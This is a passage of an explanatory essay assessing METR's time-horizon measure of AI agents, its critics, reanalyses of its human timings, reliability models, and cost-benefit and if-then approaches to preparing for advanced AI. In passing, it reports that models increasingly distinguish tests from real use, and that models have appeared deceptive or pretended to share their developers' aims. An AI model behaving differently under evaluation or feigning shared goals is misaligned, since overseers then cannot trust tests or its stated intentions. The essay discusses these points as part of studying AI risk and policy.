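Marcus returned to the subject in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), after METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview caused alarm online. He argued that a 50% success rate is a low bar, and that success at coding doesn't show whether AI can do most other things that take people as long. He also accused people who extend the trend indefinitely of the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A seven-pound baby that kept doubling its weight every four months would weigh a trillion pounds by age twelve.

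Supporters can answer the complaint about the 50% bar with METR's chart for 80% success. As foxphilip points out, that curve is lower but still exponential, and Marcus agrees about its shape. The comparison with a growing baby shows that growth must slow eventually, which few supporters deny, but not that it will slow before agents can do most computer work. We know roughly when children stop growing, but not when AI will stop improving. The longest measured time horizon has kept growing since Marcus wrote, though the set of tasks has changed.

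### Rising scores, slower gains at work

Marcus also expects the techniques behind recent progress to work best in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answer. If so, the chart could keep rising at the same pace and still mislead people about everything else. An agent might complete METR's eight-hour tasks but be unable to reliably do a day of an engineer's job. The gap between agents' performance on METR's tasks and their performance on the job might also keep growing.

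Suppose an agent's time horizon doubles every four months on tests but only once a year on real work. If both horizons start at one hour, after three years the agent will manage tasks of 512 hours, or about three months of work, on tests but only eight hours on real jobs. These rates are invented, but they show why a widening gap makes a forecast far less accurate than a fixed gap does.

This is a different problem from slow adoption. If slow adoption is holding agents back, an enthusiastic employer can already get useful work from them by reorganizing the business, but the attempt will fail if agents lack the ability to do the work.

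One reason to expect the gap to widen is what the LessWrong essay calls benchmark bias. People can write an automatic test only if they know how to recognize a correct answer. AI companies can train models against the same kind of test, so the skills that are easiest to measure are often the easiest to improve. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of GPT-4, which reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam. The exam relies heavily on remembering the law, whereas preparing a legal filing involves strategic choices that good lawyers disagree about.

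In their joint statement with the *AI 2027* team, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that AI might outscore human experts on most leading benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. The benchmarks listed included RE-Bench, part of METR's original suite. Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. In the July 2026 talk, Narayanan reported that agents' accuracy had risen dramatically in about two years, while their reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points. Ramez Naam makes a related argument from company data.

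AI companies are a good place to look for such a gap, since they are eager to use agents and much of their work is software. A comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts cites the *AI 2027* team's estimates that progress had been about 65% as fast as the team predicted, but that AI had sped up AI research by only 17% as much as it expected by then. If Cotra is right that AI is now dramatically accelerating that research, those figures are a poor guide to the present.

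Narayanan's team is also testing whether agents can do research that calls for judgment. The team gives agents a few thousand dollars and a machine learning problem that other researchers have solved but not yet published, and those researchers judge the results. In August 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on two early case studies.

*AI 2027* accepts that benchmark scores exaggerate how useful AI is, but treats the gap as smaller. It regards RE-Bench and HCAST, the sources of METR's longer tasks, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating its own development. In its scenario, agents need to master only AI research, not every kind of office work, for progress to speed up.

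Defenders of the chart also point out that performance improved at a similar rate on METR's messier tasks as on its tidier ones. That suggests the gap between the two is fixed rather than widening, although even METR's messiest tasks were tidier than much real work. It would help to know whether training on tasks that a program can check makes agents better at work that no program can check. Cotra observes that outsiders can't easily find out, because they don't know what AI companies train their models on.

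### Building resilience instead of forecasting dates

Governments that doubt the chart can still prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor want them to concentrate on resilience, which they define as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. Governments would strengthen systems that attackers or faulty agents might damage, such as hospital computers and power grids, so that fewer attacks succeeded and recovery was quicker. They wouldn't need to know which model will be dangerous, or when.

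Narayanan and Kapoor contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. Governments could do this by licensing developers or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nuclear nonproliferation is enforceable partly because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A government that relied on restrictions would therefore gain a few months, and would be badly exposed if the restrictions failed.

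Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is cybersecurity. Programs that find security flaws automatically, on a scale no person could match, have been freely available for years. Governments didn't ban them, and software makers used them to find and fix flaws in their own products. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the early internet was far from safe and that 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites. They expect AI to cause disruption too, with schools, hospitals and small government agencies at particular risk.

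They leave room for restrictions but set a higher bar for measures that act on undemonstrated harm, limit people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypass the normal legislative process. They think testing models before release could help by giving defenders more time. In the 2025 debate, Cotra asked what should happen if a controlled trial showed that AI could guide random high school students through making smallpox. Narayanan said he could imagine supporting some kind of pause if the evidence was compelling and the pause would keep the capability from attackers.

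Most of the measures they recommend would be useful however AI develops, including research on risks, protection for whistleblowers and early warning systems. But they also want to encourage competition and the release of open models, which they acknowledge could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. This part of their policy relies on their forecast being right, and they advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

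Resilience also takes time to build because it needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the US federal government isn't known for being good at this. In May 2026 they had still not seen concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides of the debate support. So even a government that accepts their whole account of AI would have to start early.

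## The case for preparing without trusting any forecast

*AI 2027* and its critics disagree by decades about when AI will be able to do most work, yet both call for some preparation to start now. They can agree on this because a precaution can be worth taking even if the agents it guards against arrive late or never.

Governments have to decide before the evidence is conclusive, a problem that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early risks "entrenching ineffective interventions", or even harmful ones, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Waiting may not resolve the uncertainty either, because developers keep much of what they know private and tests before release don't reliably predict what happens afterwards. The report makes no policy recommendations.

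### How likely do the agents have to be?

One way to decide is to compare the cost of a measure with the loss it would prevent on average. The measure is worth taking if

p × r × L > C

A measure to prepare now breaks even when p, the chance that general-purpose agents arrive before a later response could work, equals C / (r × L). Here C is the cost of the measure, L is the loss, and r is the share of that loss that preparing now would avoid. Anyone who thinks p is higher than this break-even probability should support the measure.

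Suppose a country would lose $500 billion if general-purpose agents arrived before it was ready, and a $2 billion program of testing and better computer security would avoid a tenth of that loss. With these invented figures, the program breaks even if the probability of agents arriving too early is 2 / (0.1 × 500), or 4%. If the probability is 20%, the program prevents an average loss of $10 billion, five times its cost. Someone who puts the probability at 5% and someone who puts it at 80% should both support the program, so they don't need to agree on a forecast.

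The answer changes quickly when the measure costs more or works less well:

| Invented measure | C | r | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and security program | $2 billion | 10% | 4% |
| The same program, a tenth as effective | $2 billion | 1% | 40% |
| The same program, almost useless | $2 billion | 0.3% | None: it never pays |
| A long halt to AI development | $100 billion | 50% | 40% |

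At a break-even of 40%, the decision depends on the forecast again. Doubt about r can weaken the case as much as a high cost can. If the program is equally likely to work as planned or do nothing, its average r is 5% and the break-even doubles to 8%. If it does as much harm as good, r is zero and the program isn't justified under any forecast.

The longer a measure takes to put in place, the less likely it is to be ready in time if work starts later. The AI Futures Project rejects the view that society shouldn't prepare for "insufficiently immediate" risks. Judged by lead time, a danger five years away is immediate enough to prepare for now if the preparation takes five years.

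*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies similar reasoning to the chance that AI kills everyone. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year. Jones's main example assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, half of it preventable. It also assumes that spending one year's GDP would remove half of the preventable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year.

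Jones also works out when the best amount is nothing. In a simplified form, spending is worthwhile only if

ξ × T × W > 1

where ξ is the share of the preventable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years before the danger comes, and W is what people would pay to remove all of the preventable risk, in years of GDP. In the main example this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If spending is five times less effective, the result falls to 0.6 and the country should spend nothing. The same is true if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

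Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including an extinction risk anywhere from zero to 2%. Spending at least 1% of GDP to reduce that risk was best in 65% of them, and spending nothing was best in 33%. The percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they aren't the odds that spending is wise. But they show that a measure that barely works may not be worth buying, even with human extinction at stake.

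### Vast losses and tiny probabilities

If L is large enough, the rule seems to justify any cost, however small p is. Some philosophers count the loss of every future generation, which makes L enormous. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that this reasoning "overshoots". Governments that followed it would impose extreme costs on people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters wouldn't accept that.

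They answer by using ordinary cost-benefit analysis and counting only people alive now. This limits L, so tiny probabilities no longer automatically justify large spending. In the invented example, a one-in-a-million chance would justify spending $50,000 rather than $2 billion.

Shulman and Thornley still conclude that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war), they calculate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They argue that the estimates needn't be accurate, since the risk often only has to exceed some low value to justify the spending.

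This answers the objection about vast losses, but someone still has to show that p exceeds the low value. AI contributes most to the total, and Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative. C can be vast too, because it should include any lives lost by delaying AI. Jones found in earlier work that if AI reduces mortality, relatively large risks can be worth taking to get it.

### Measures worth having in any case

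Some measures would be useful even if general-purpose agents never arrived. If B stands for a measure's other benefits, the rule becomes p × r × L + B > C. When B is greater than C, the measure is justified whatever the value of p. Better security for hospital computers may well pass this test, since criminals already attack them.

The joint statement in *Asterisk* shows how much people with different forecasts can agree on how to prepare. In late 2025, three of the people who wrote *AI 2027* gave median dates between 2030 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything people can. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't expect it any time soon. All five nevertheless wanted developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to check AI systems regularly, and governments to hire people who understand the technology. They also agreed that current AI shouldn't have autonomous control of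 critical systems such as nuclear weapons.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, looked for such measures more systematically. For CFG's *AI Preparedness*, evaluators assessed more than forty proposals against five possible futures, from a plateau in AI progress to AI that automates its own development. They also judged how urgent, difficult and politically realistic each proposal was. CFG kept twenty, including recruiting AI experts into government at close to industry pay and using AI to defend critical infrastructure.

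A measure that does well in every future can still be expensive or difficult to carry out. CFG's list also includes harmonizing financial regulation across the EU, which it rates as very difficult and politically unlikely, and building a joint European AI laboratory modeled on CERN. CFG warns governments against picking only the items they like, because many of the items depend on one another. The full package therefore has a high C, and the case for it rests largely on the evaluators' judgment.

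### Commitments that wait for a signal

Few expensive measures would be worth having if no dangerous AI ability appeared. But a government or company can decide on them now and pay most of the cost only if one does. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop this idea, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a developer's model has a specified ability, the developer must have specified safeguards in place. If they aren't ready, it delays releasing the model or stops developing it.

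Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The "tripwire" is a model that could give a malicious person without deep expertise a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A developer with such a model could release it only in ways that reliably kept determined users from getting that help. It would also have to store the model where terrorists were very unlikely to steal it. A developer that couldn't meet both conditions shouldn't release the model or even keep it.

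People who expect the ability soon can support this commitment because it would bring strong safeguards soon. People who think it is decades away, or impossible, can support it because they expect it to require little more than testing.

The hypothetical halt to AI development costs $100 billion and avoids half of a $500 billion loss, so imposing it today makes sense only if p is above 40%. Suppose instead that a law imposes the halt only when tests show that general-purpose agents are close, and that drafting the law and running the tests cost $0.5 billion. With perfect tests, the country pays for the halt only when it is needed, and the halt then saves $150 billion more than it costs. The law is therefore worth preparing if p is above 0.5 / 150, or about 0.3%.

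Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose they give timely warning in only half of the cases where agents are coming, and a false alarm in a tenth of the cases where they aren't. The break-even then rises to about 12%, mostly because of the false alarms, which cost $100 billion each.

The signal has to be valid, meaning that it detects the dangerous ability and little else. For weapons, the ideal test would give amateurs the model and see whether they succeeded more often than amateurs without it. Nobody can run that experiment safely. Researchers can substitute a harmless microbe, but even that is slow and expensive, so developers mostly rely on quicker and easier tests. A model that fails an easy test is probably not dangerous, but passing one doesn't show that it is. Results can also overstate a model's ability if it has memorized similar questions, or understate it if the model would do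 much better with better tools. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

The signal also has to come early enough to leave time to build the safeguards. Karnofsky suggests a buffer, so that the commitment takes effect when a model gets close to the tripwire. Suppose agents became dangerous at a time horizon of 167 hours and the safeguards took a year to build. Work would have to start at about 17 hours if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, or at about 51 hours if it doubled every seven. Choosing the buffer therefore requires some view of how fast AI is improving, even for people who want to avoid forecasts.

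Earlier signals are often less convincing, as the AI company Anthropic found. In 2025 it added protections against weapons misuse because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Anthropic (2026) later described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most of the quick tests, but passing them didn't show that the models were dangerous. It supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

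Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, concludes from this in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough for a campaign for global action to succeed. Anthropic could act on weak evidence because it could manage the protections by itself, but weak evidence is much less likely to persuade rival companies and governments to accept a halt.

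Even a good signal is useless if nobody acts on it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, imagines the triggers a cautious person might have written in 2020, such as AI that appears deceptive or pretends to share its developers' aims. Models have since done these things or come close, and development has continued. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's 2026 revision of that policy dropped a commitment not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. The company argued that keeping the commitment while competitors pressed on wouldn't make the world safer. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI's reviewers prefer honesty about such limits to promises a company won't keep, but worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse. Karnofsky had warned in 2024 that voluntary commitments wouldn't be enough in the long run and that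 regulation would have to follow.

### Bad targets and worn-out tests

Regulation has its own risk, because lawmakers may choose the wrong target. Some current rules apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers, which such thresholds may miss. Companies make similar mistakes. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic's focus on preventing the theft of its models led it to neglect more ordinary security work.

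Early rules can also protect the companies that are already ahead. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A $10 million bill for tests and paperwork would hardly matter to a company spending that much, but it could put a small competitor out of business.

Lawmakers can reduce both problems by basing duties on what a model can do, exempting developers whose models are far from the tripwire, and setting a date to review the rules. They can also let companies try out safeguards first, as Karnofsky recommends, and then require the ones that work. Transformer discusses a proposal from researchers who want a "blueprint" that matches possible developments with policy responses, so people can debate a response before they need it. All of this takes time, though, and Karnofsky cautioned that if dangerous abilities came within a few years, if-then commitments might not be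 developed enough to contain them.

Saturated tests create a more immediate problem. If a law had set its threshold at a 30-hour time horizon, a model could have crossed it during the months in 2026 when METR's test suite was saturated, and no one could have proved it.

One solution is to put the burden of proof on the developer, so that the safeguards apply unless it can show that its model is below the threshold. The rules then become stricter by default when a test saturates. Anthropic did much the same when it turned on its protections in 2025. False alarms become more common under this approach, which is tolerable when the safeguard is a filter that blocks questions about weapons, but not when each false alarm halts AI development at a cost of $100 billion. Anyone who wants to keep such costly measures in reserve therefore has to pay for harder tests before the current ones saturate.

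## Are human completion times a sound yardstick?

Forecasts based on METR's chart, and any law with a threshold in hours, depend on METR knowing how long people take to complete its tasks. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, which Transformer published in January 2026, criticizes those timings and concludes that the chart "cannot be saved". Most of Witkin's facts come from METR's own papers, so the dispute is mainly about how much those facts weaken the chart.

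### The people METR timed

Witkin's main complaint concerns HCAST, the set that supplies most of the tasks longer than a minute. METR recruited 140 engineers for it, mostly through its employees' professional contacts, and they made 563 attempts. The original time horizons used 286 successful attempts at 97 tasks, which is about three per task and probably fewer for the hardest ones. Witkin thinks the times of three people who share a social network can't show how long "humans" take.

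Three timings leave a lot of error in the estimate for any one task. Alexander Barry, in a March 2026 note for METR, compared people who had completed the same task and estimated that 80% of single timings fall within a factor of three of the task's true length. If the errors are independent, averaging three timings narrows that to a factor of about 1.8, and the remaining errors partly cancel across a hundred tasks. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares, so who the people were and how they worked matter more than how many people METR timed.

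METR paid its contractors $50 to $100 an hour, which Witkin argues rewarded slow work. METR also offered a speed bonus, but only to the fastest person on each task. Suppose three people on $80 an hour take two hours on average. The bonus would be $160, so a one-in-three chance of it is worth about $53, less than the $80 each could earn by taking an extra hour. But slowing down pays better only for someone who has no other work. Anyone who can start another task earns the same $80 there, with a chance of more bonuses, and some of METR's contractors gave up on tasks early because moving on paid better. The pay scheme may therefore have encouraged people to hurry as much as it encouraged them to work slowly.

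A stronger objection is that the people being timed were unfamiliar with the tasks. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR had designed the tasks to need little background knowledge, yet people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information.

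METR also gave contractors some real issues from its own code. The engineers who maintain that code were 5 to 18 times faster. Witkin infers that the times in the suite are inflated, "possibly by quite a lot". If a task takes contractors five hours but an engineer with the right expertise only one, calling it a five-hour task exaggerates how much skilled labor an agent can replace.

The maintainers' advantage probably overstates the error in the suite, because they were working on code they knew, whereas METR's tasks are mostly self-contained. An agent also starts each task without experience of the project, so it is fair to compare its ability with a newcomer's. But an employer choosing between an agent and an experienced member of staff needs to know how long that person would take. If the maintainers' ratio applied to that employer's work, GPT-6 Astra's forty hours would shrink to between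 two and eight.

Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, conceded several of these points in a January 2026 note for METR, including that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's contractors, and that different conventions for handling human times could change the horizons by more than 25%.

One correction would lengthen the estimated task times, though. METR ignores the times of people who failed. If someone works for six hours without finishing, that is some evidence that the task takes more than six hours. Survival analysis, a statistical method developed for studies that end while some patients are still alive, can use this evidence. ErnestScribbler found that including failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, which would offset part of the inflation Witkin describes.

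*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post that takes the opposite side to Witkin, gives much more weight to human failures. It compares agents' success rates with people's at each task length, and defines the horizon as the length at which the two curves cross. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months by METR's measure over the same period. But the result depends on how often METR's contractors failed, and many of them failed because they were bored or had the wrong expertise. When the curves are close together, a small improvement by the agent can also move the crossing point a long way.

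### Few tasks, and some public answers

The small number of tasks is a separate weakness. In December 2025, the LessWrong user shash42 pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* that the leading models' horizons had been between one and four hours all year, and that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. Solving one or two more of them could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon.

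A few tasks can noticeably change a model's measured horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours, but METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The fitted curve gave such a low estimate because the model failed all six tasks of two to four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests. shash42 suspects that Anthropic, the model's developer, had been cautious about teaching it to hack, which would mean that a safety policy lowered the measured horizon.

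METR publishes descriptions of the HCAST tasks, so a developer could lengthen its model's horizon by training it on cybersecurity contests and machine learning problems. shash42 doesn't accuse anyone of doing this deliberately. Developers already have other reasons to train on such problems, and that training alone could make horizons grow faster than general ability.

shash42 also suspected that METR's formula made exponential growth almost inevitable. A METR employee replied by fitting a different curve, and another reader used a method that assumes no particular curve. Both still found roughly exponential growth, with wider margins of error. According to the employee, the pattern arises because the tasks are spread fairly evenly across doublings of length and models' raw scores have risen at a steady rate.

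That explanation also shows how small differences in score become large differences in hours. One commenter gave the overall scores as 66% for OpenAI's o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. On METR's chart at the time, Opus 4.5 had about twice the horizon of GPT-5 and three times that of o3.

Some of the models' successes may also come from memory. Witkin notes that about 34% of all HCAST tasks have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. Witkin could identify 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in METR's original suite. Eleven of those 35 contained tasks with public solutions, and another ten contained tasks that were public but whose solutions were not.

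Barry tested for this in the enlarged suite by leaving out the 15% of tasks that METR classes as public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, sometimes upwards. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, almost entirely because it had done so well on the RE-Bench research problems. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorization. Barry suspects the fall just shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. The test would miss any task that METR classes as private but whose answer is online.

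### Errors that shift the line and errors that tilt it

Supporters of the chart can accept inflated times and still defend its slope, since a constant error delays the forecast dates only modestly. Witkin's answer is that the error may not be constant. Suppose a task's measured time M is related to its true time T by

M = c × T^k

Taking logarithms gives log₂ M = log₂ c + k × log₂ T. If k is 1, every time is wrong by the same factor, c, so the line on METR's chart moves up or down but the doubling time stays the same. If k is greater than 1, METR exaggerates the times for long tasks more than for short ones. Each true doubling looks like k doublings, so progress looks k times as fast as it is.

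Witkin expects an error of this second kind. Nobody can do a ten-second task in much less than ten seconds, but someone with the right expertise might finish a "long" task in a fraction of the time.

Kwa replies that the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, so even an error that grows with length wouldn't change the doubling time much. This is a good answer for the whole record but a poor one for recent growth. Suppose that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is really eight hours, not forty, and that the earlier figures are right:

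| Period | Doubling time as measured | Doubling time if the latest horizon is five times too long |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to November 2026 | 5.8 months | 6.7 months |
| February 2025 to November 2026 | 3.9 months | 7.0 months |

The long-run trend hardly changes, but the recent acceleration disappears. Kwa acknowledges the problem and credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing it out. Most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so if METR has consistently overestimated or underestimated their length, it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

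METR's human completion times may be wrong in both directions. Barry thinks the times for most of the longest tasks are probably overestimates, because the highest values in any set of noisy measurements tend to be too high by chance. When Barry treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, recent models' horizons fell by only 10% to 15%, so wild overestimates of a few long tasks can't explain the high horizons. On the other hand, if the people who succeed at long tasks tend to be unusually fast, METR's times for those tasks are too short.

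### What two reanalyses found

METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping. It draws random samples from its data thousands of times, varying the task families, tasks and agents' attempts, and refits the curve each time. The human times stay fixed, so Witkin is right that the intervals leave out any error in those times. Witkin also predicted that intervals for the human times themselves would be "enormous".

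In a reanalysis posted on LessWrong on November 29, 2026, ErnestScribbler added the missing uncertainty in human completion times, which came from failed attempts, tasks with few attempts, and tasks for which METR had only an estimated time. ErnestScribbler carried that uncertainty through to the horizons and then to the doubling time. The horizons' intervals widened by 14%, much less than one would expect from Witkin's criticism, though the time for any single task may still be very uncertain.

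A bias shared by everyone METR timed could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time stayed within 10% throughout.

ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether stronger people were given the harder tasks. That bias would make k less than 1, so true progress would be faster than the chart shows. Testing for it requires data that ErnestScribbler has requested from METR. The results show that the slope doesn't depend much on chance variation among the people METR timed, but those people may still be unrepresentative of the profession, and no reanalysis of their timings can establish how quickly other engineers would have worked.

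Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, took the human times as given and asked how well they predict difficulty for AI. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis, published in October 2026, dropped this assumption and used METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

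They replaced the formula's straight line with a spline, a flexible curve made of short pieces joined smoothly. The curve could be steep in some places and flat in others, but average difficulty could never fall as tasks got longer, and all 26 models had to share the same curve. The fuller of their two versions uses item response theory and also gives each task its own difficulty. If most models fail a ten-minute task, this version treats it as harder than other ten-minute tasks.

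A flexible curve can fit chance patterns in the data, so they tested theirs on results it hadn't seen. They divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group's results from a curve fitted to the other four. Both versions beat the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy.

They found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with human completion time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. This is a measured example of Lewis's (2026) earlier objection, in *General capability*, that no scale of AI progress has steps of equal value.

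METR's recordings suggest a possible reason for the flat stretch. If people spend between a quarter and three-quarters of a ten-minute task on the instructions, the work itself could take from two and a half to seven and a half minutes. The total time is then a poor measure of how hard the work is.

The flat stretch mostly affects models from the GPT-4 era, whose horizons were 2 to 15 minutes. Some of their revised horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the new curves almost match the old line.

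Nguyen and Fithian's method also gives each model an ability score that doesn't have to be converted into minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is perfect). METR's chart therefore seems to track growth in ability on its tasks well, even where the conversion into minutes is poor. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that this growth has been exponential. But they assume that the human times are sound and the tasks representative, so their results don't resolve Witkin's objections.

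They also warn that the relationship between length and difficulty may change beyond 30 hours, where the data ends. If there is another range in which longer tasks are barely harder, a small gain in ability could take an agent's horizon from a week to a month. Cotra's idea that many long projects are really collections of shorter tasks implies that there is such a range. A colleague of Cotra's at METR has suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, since work that people can divide among themselves isn't harder just because there is more of it.

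### When an agent solves nearly everything

To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails. Claude Opus 4.6 failed so few that the confidence interval for this length ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the upper limit depends on extending the fitted curve to more than twice the length of the longest task. The lower limit reflects random samples that happened to contain harder tasks.

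There are so few failures on long tasks that results on very short tasks can shift the fitted curve. When Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its performance was better. Its occasional failures on short tasks had made the curve slope gently, so it didn't drop to 50% until 12 hours. Without those failures, the curve could stay high for longer and then fall steeply.

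Barry tried several other changes, which also lowered the estimate:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| No failures on tasks under 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| Corrected for random error in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, corrected for random error | 5 hours 20 minutes |

To make the correction, Barry added more random error to the human times, measured how much the horizon grew, and worked backwards to estimate the horizon with no error. Barry cautions against relying on the exact results, because adding the same amount of error sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. All the figures in the table lie within the interval METR had already published. The highest and lowest differ by only 1.2 doublings, or about four months of progress at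 the recent pace and eight at the older one.

The November 2026 suite eases this problem but relies mostly on estimated task lengths. Barry calculated that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, which makes them somewhat less accurate than timing one person on the task.

### Which claims survive

The horizons are accurate enough to show very large changes. GPT-4's horizon was about three and a half minutes on the revised tasks, and even the lowest figure for Opus 4.6 in the table is about 90 times that. No error measured so far comes close to explaining that difference.

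Smaller differences in horizon mean much less. Kwa doesn't know whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 3.5 hours or 6.5, and sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. A law that took effect at a horizon of exactly 30 hours would require more precision than METR can provide. The horizons also don't support claims about people in general or about experienced staff working on their own code.

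The long-run growth rate is better supported. Kwa still defends a doubling every six or seven months, and METR's January 2026 revision left the doubling time since 2019 almost unchanged at 196 days, though it reused the old results for the earliest models. The trend also does not depend on the one-step tasks that METR's own staff timed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the published version of the original paper, reports that without those tasks, growth from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate since 2019.

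The recent acceleration is less certain. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 when METR changed the tasks, although the actual pace of AI improvement was the same. The steepest part of the trend line also depends most on tasks that nobody has timed. A forecast that uses a doubling time of 3.6 months should therefore also give the dates for a doubling time of seven months.

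More human timings would narrow that range, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of fifty new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

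## What a 50% success rate says about dependable work

A 50% success rate is an average, and success can vary widely between tasks. METR reported that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon and never solved another third.

Other models behave similarly. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated attempts at the same task either all passed or all failed in 83% of cases. That figure would be about 60% if the attempts were independent and only a task's length affected the chance of success.

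This affects how much an agent gains from trying again. The table compares two imaginary agents, each with an average success rate of 50%:

| | Even chance on every task | A third always solved, a third never, a third even chance |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds | 50% | 50% |
| At least one of five attempts succeeds | 97% | 66% |
| All five attempts succeed | 3% | 34% |

Two agents can both have a 50% success rate if one solves each task on half its attempts and the other always solves half the tasks and always fails the rest. The second agent gains less from retries, but it is more useful to a manager who knows which tasks it always solves, because the manager can give it those and leave the rest to people. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an average success rate can't distinguish between two such agents.

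It is hard to know in advance which tasks an agent will solve. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, agents' confidence now matches their average accuracy better than it did, but they have not consistently become better at telling which tasks they will solve. Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 models released over 18 months, measuring such things as whether an agent got the same result twice and coped with a reworded request. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, but reliability improved only modestly.

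### The half-life model

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that real tasks often need a success rate of 95% or more. METR publishes horizons only for 50% and 80%, so anyone who wants the horizon for a higher rate has to estimate it from a model of how agents fail.

The simplest such model comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and the same chance with Tuesday's, it has only a 25% chance of completing both. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes that the chance of failing is the same for every minute a person would need. Success then declines like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon as its half-life. For a task of length t and a 50% horizon of h,

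chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

The horizon for any success rate p is therefore h × log₂(1/p), where h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times h, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times h. GPT-6 Astra, with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, would have an 80% horizon of about 13 hours and a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes.

Ord found that this model fitted METR's original data about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. The model may also explain why agents fail at long tasks. If one bad step ruins a task, an agent has more chances to fail at a task with more steps. An agent that could notice and repair its mistakes would do better than the model predicts.

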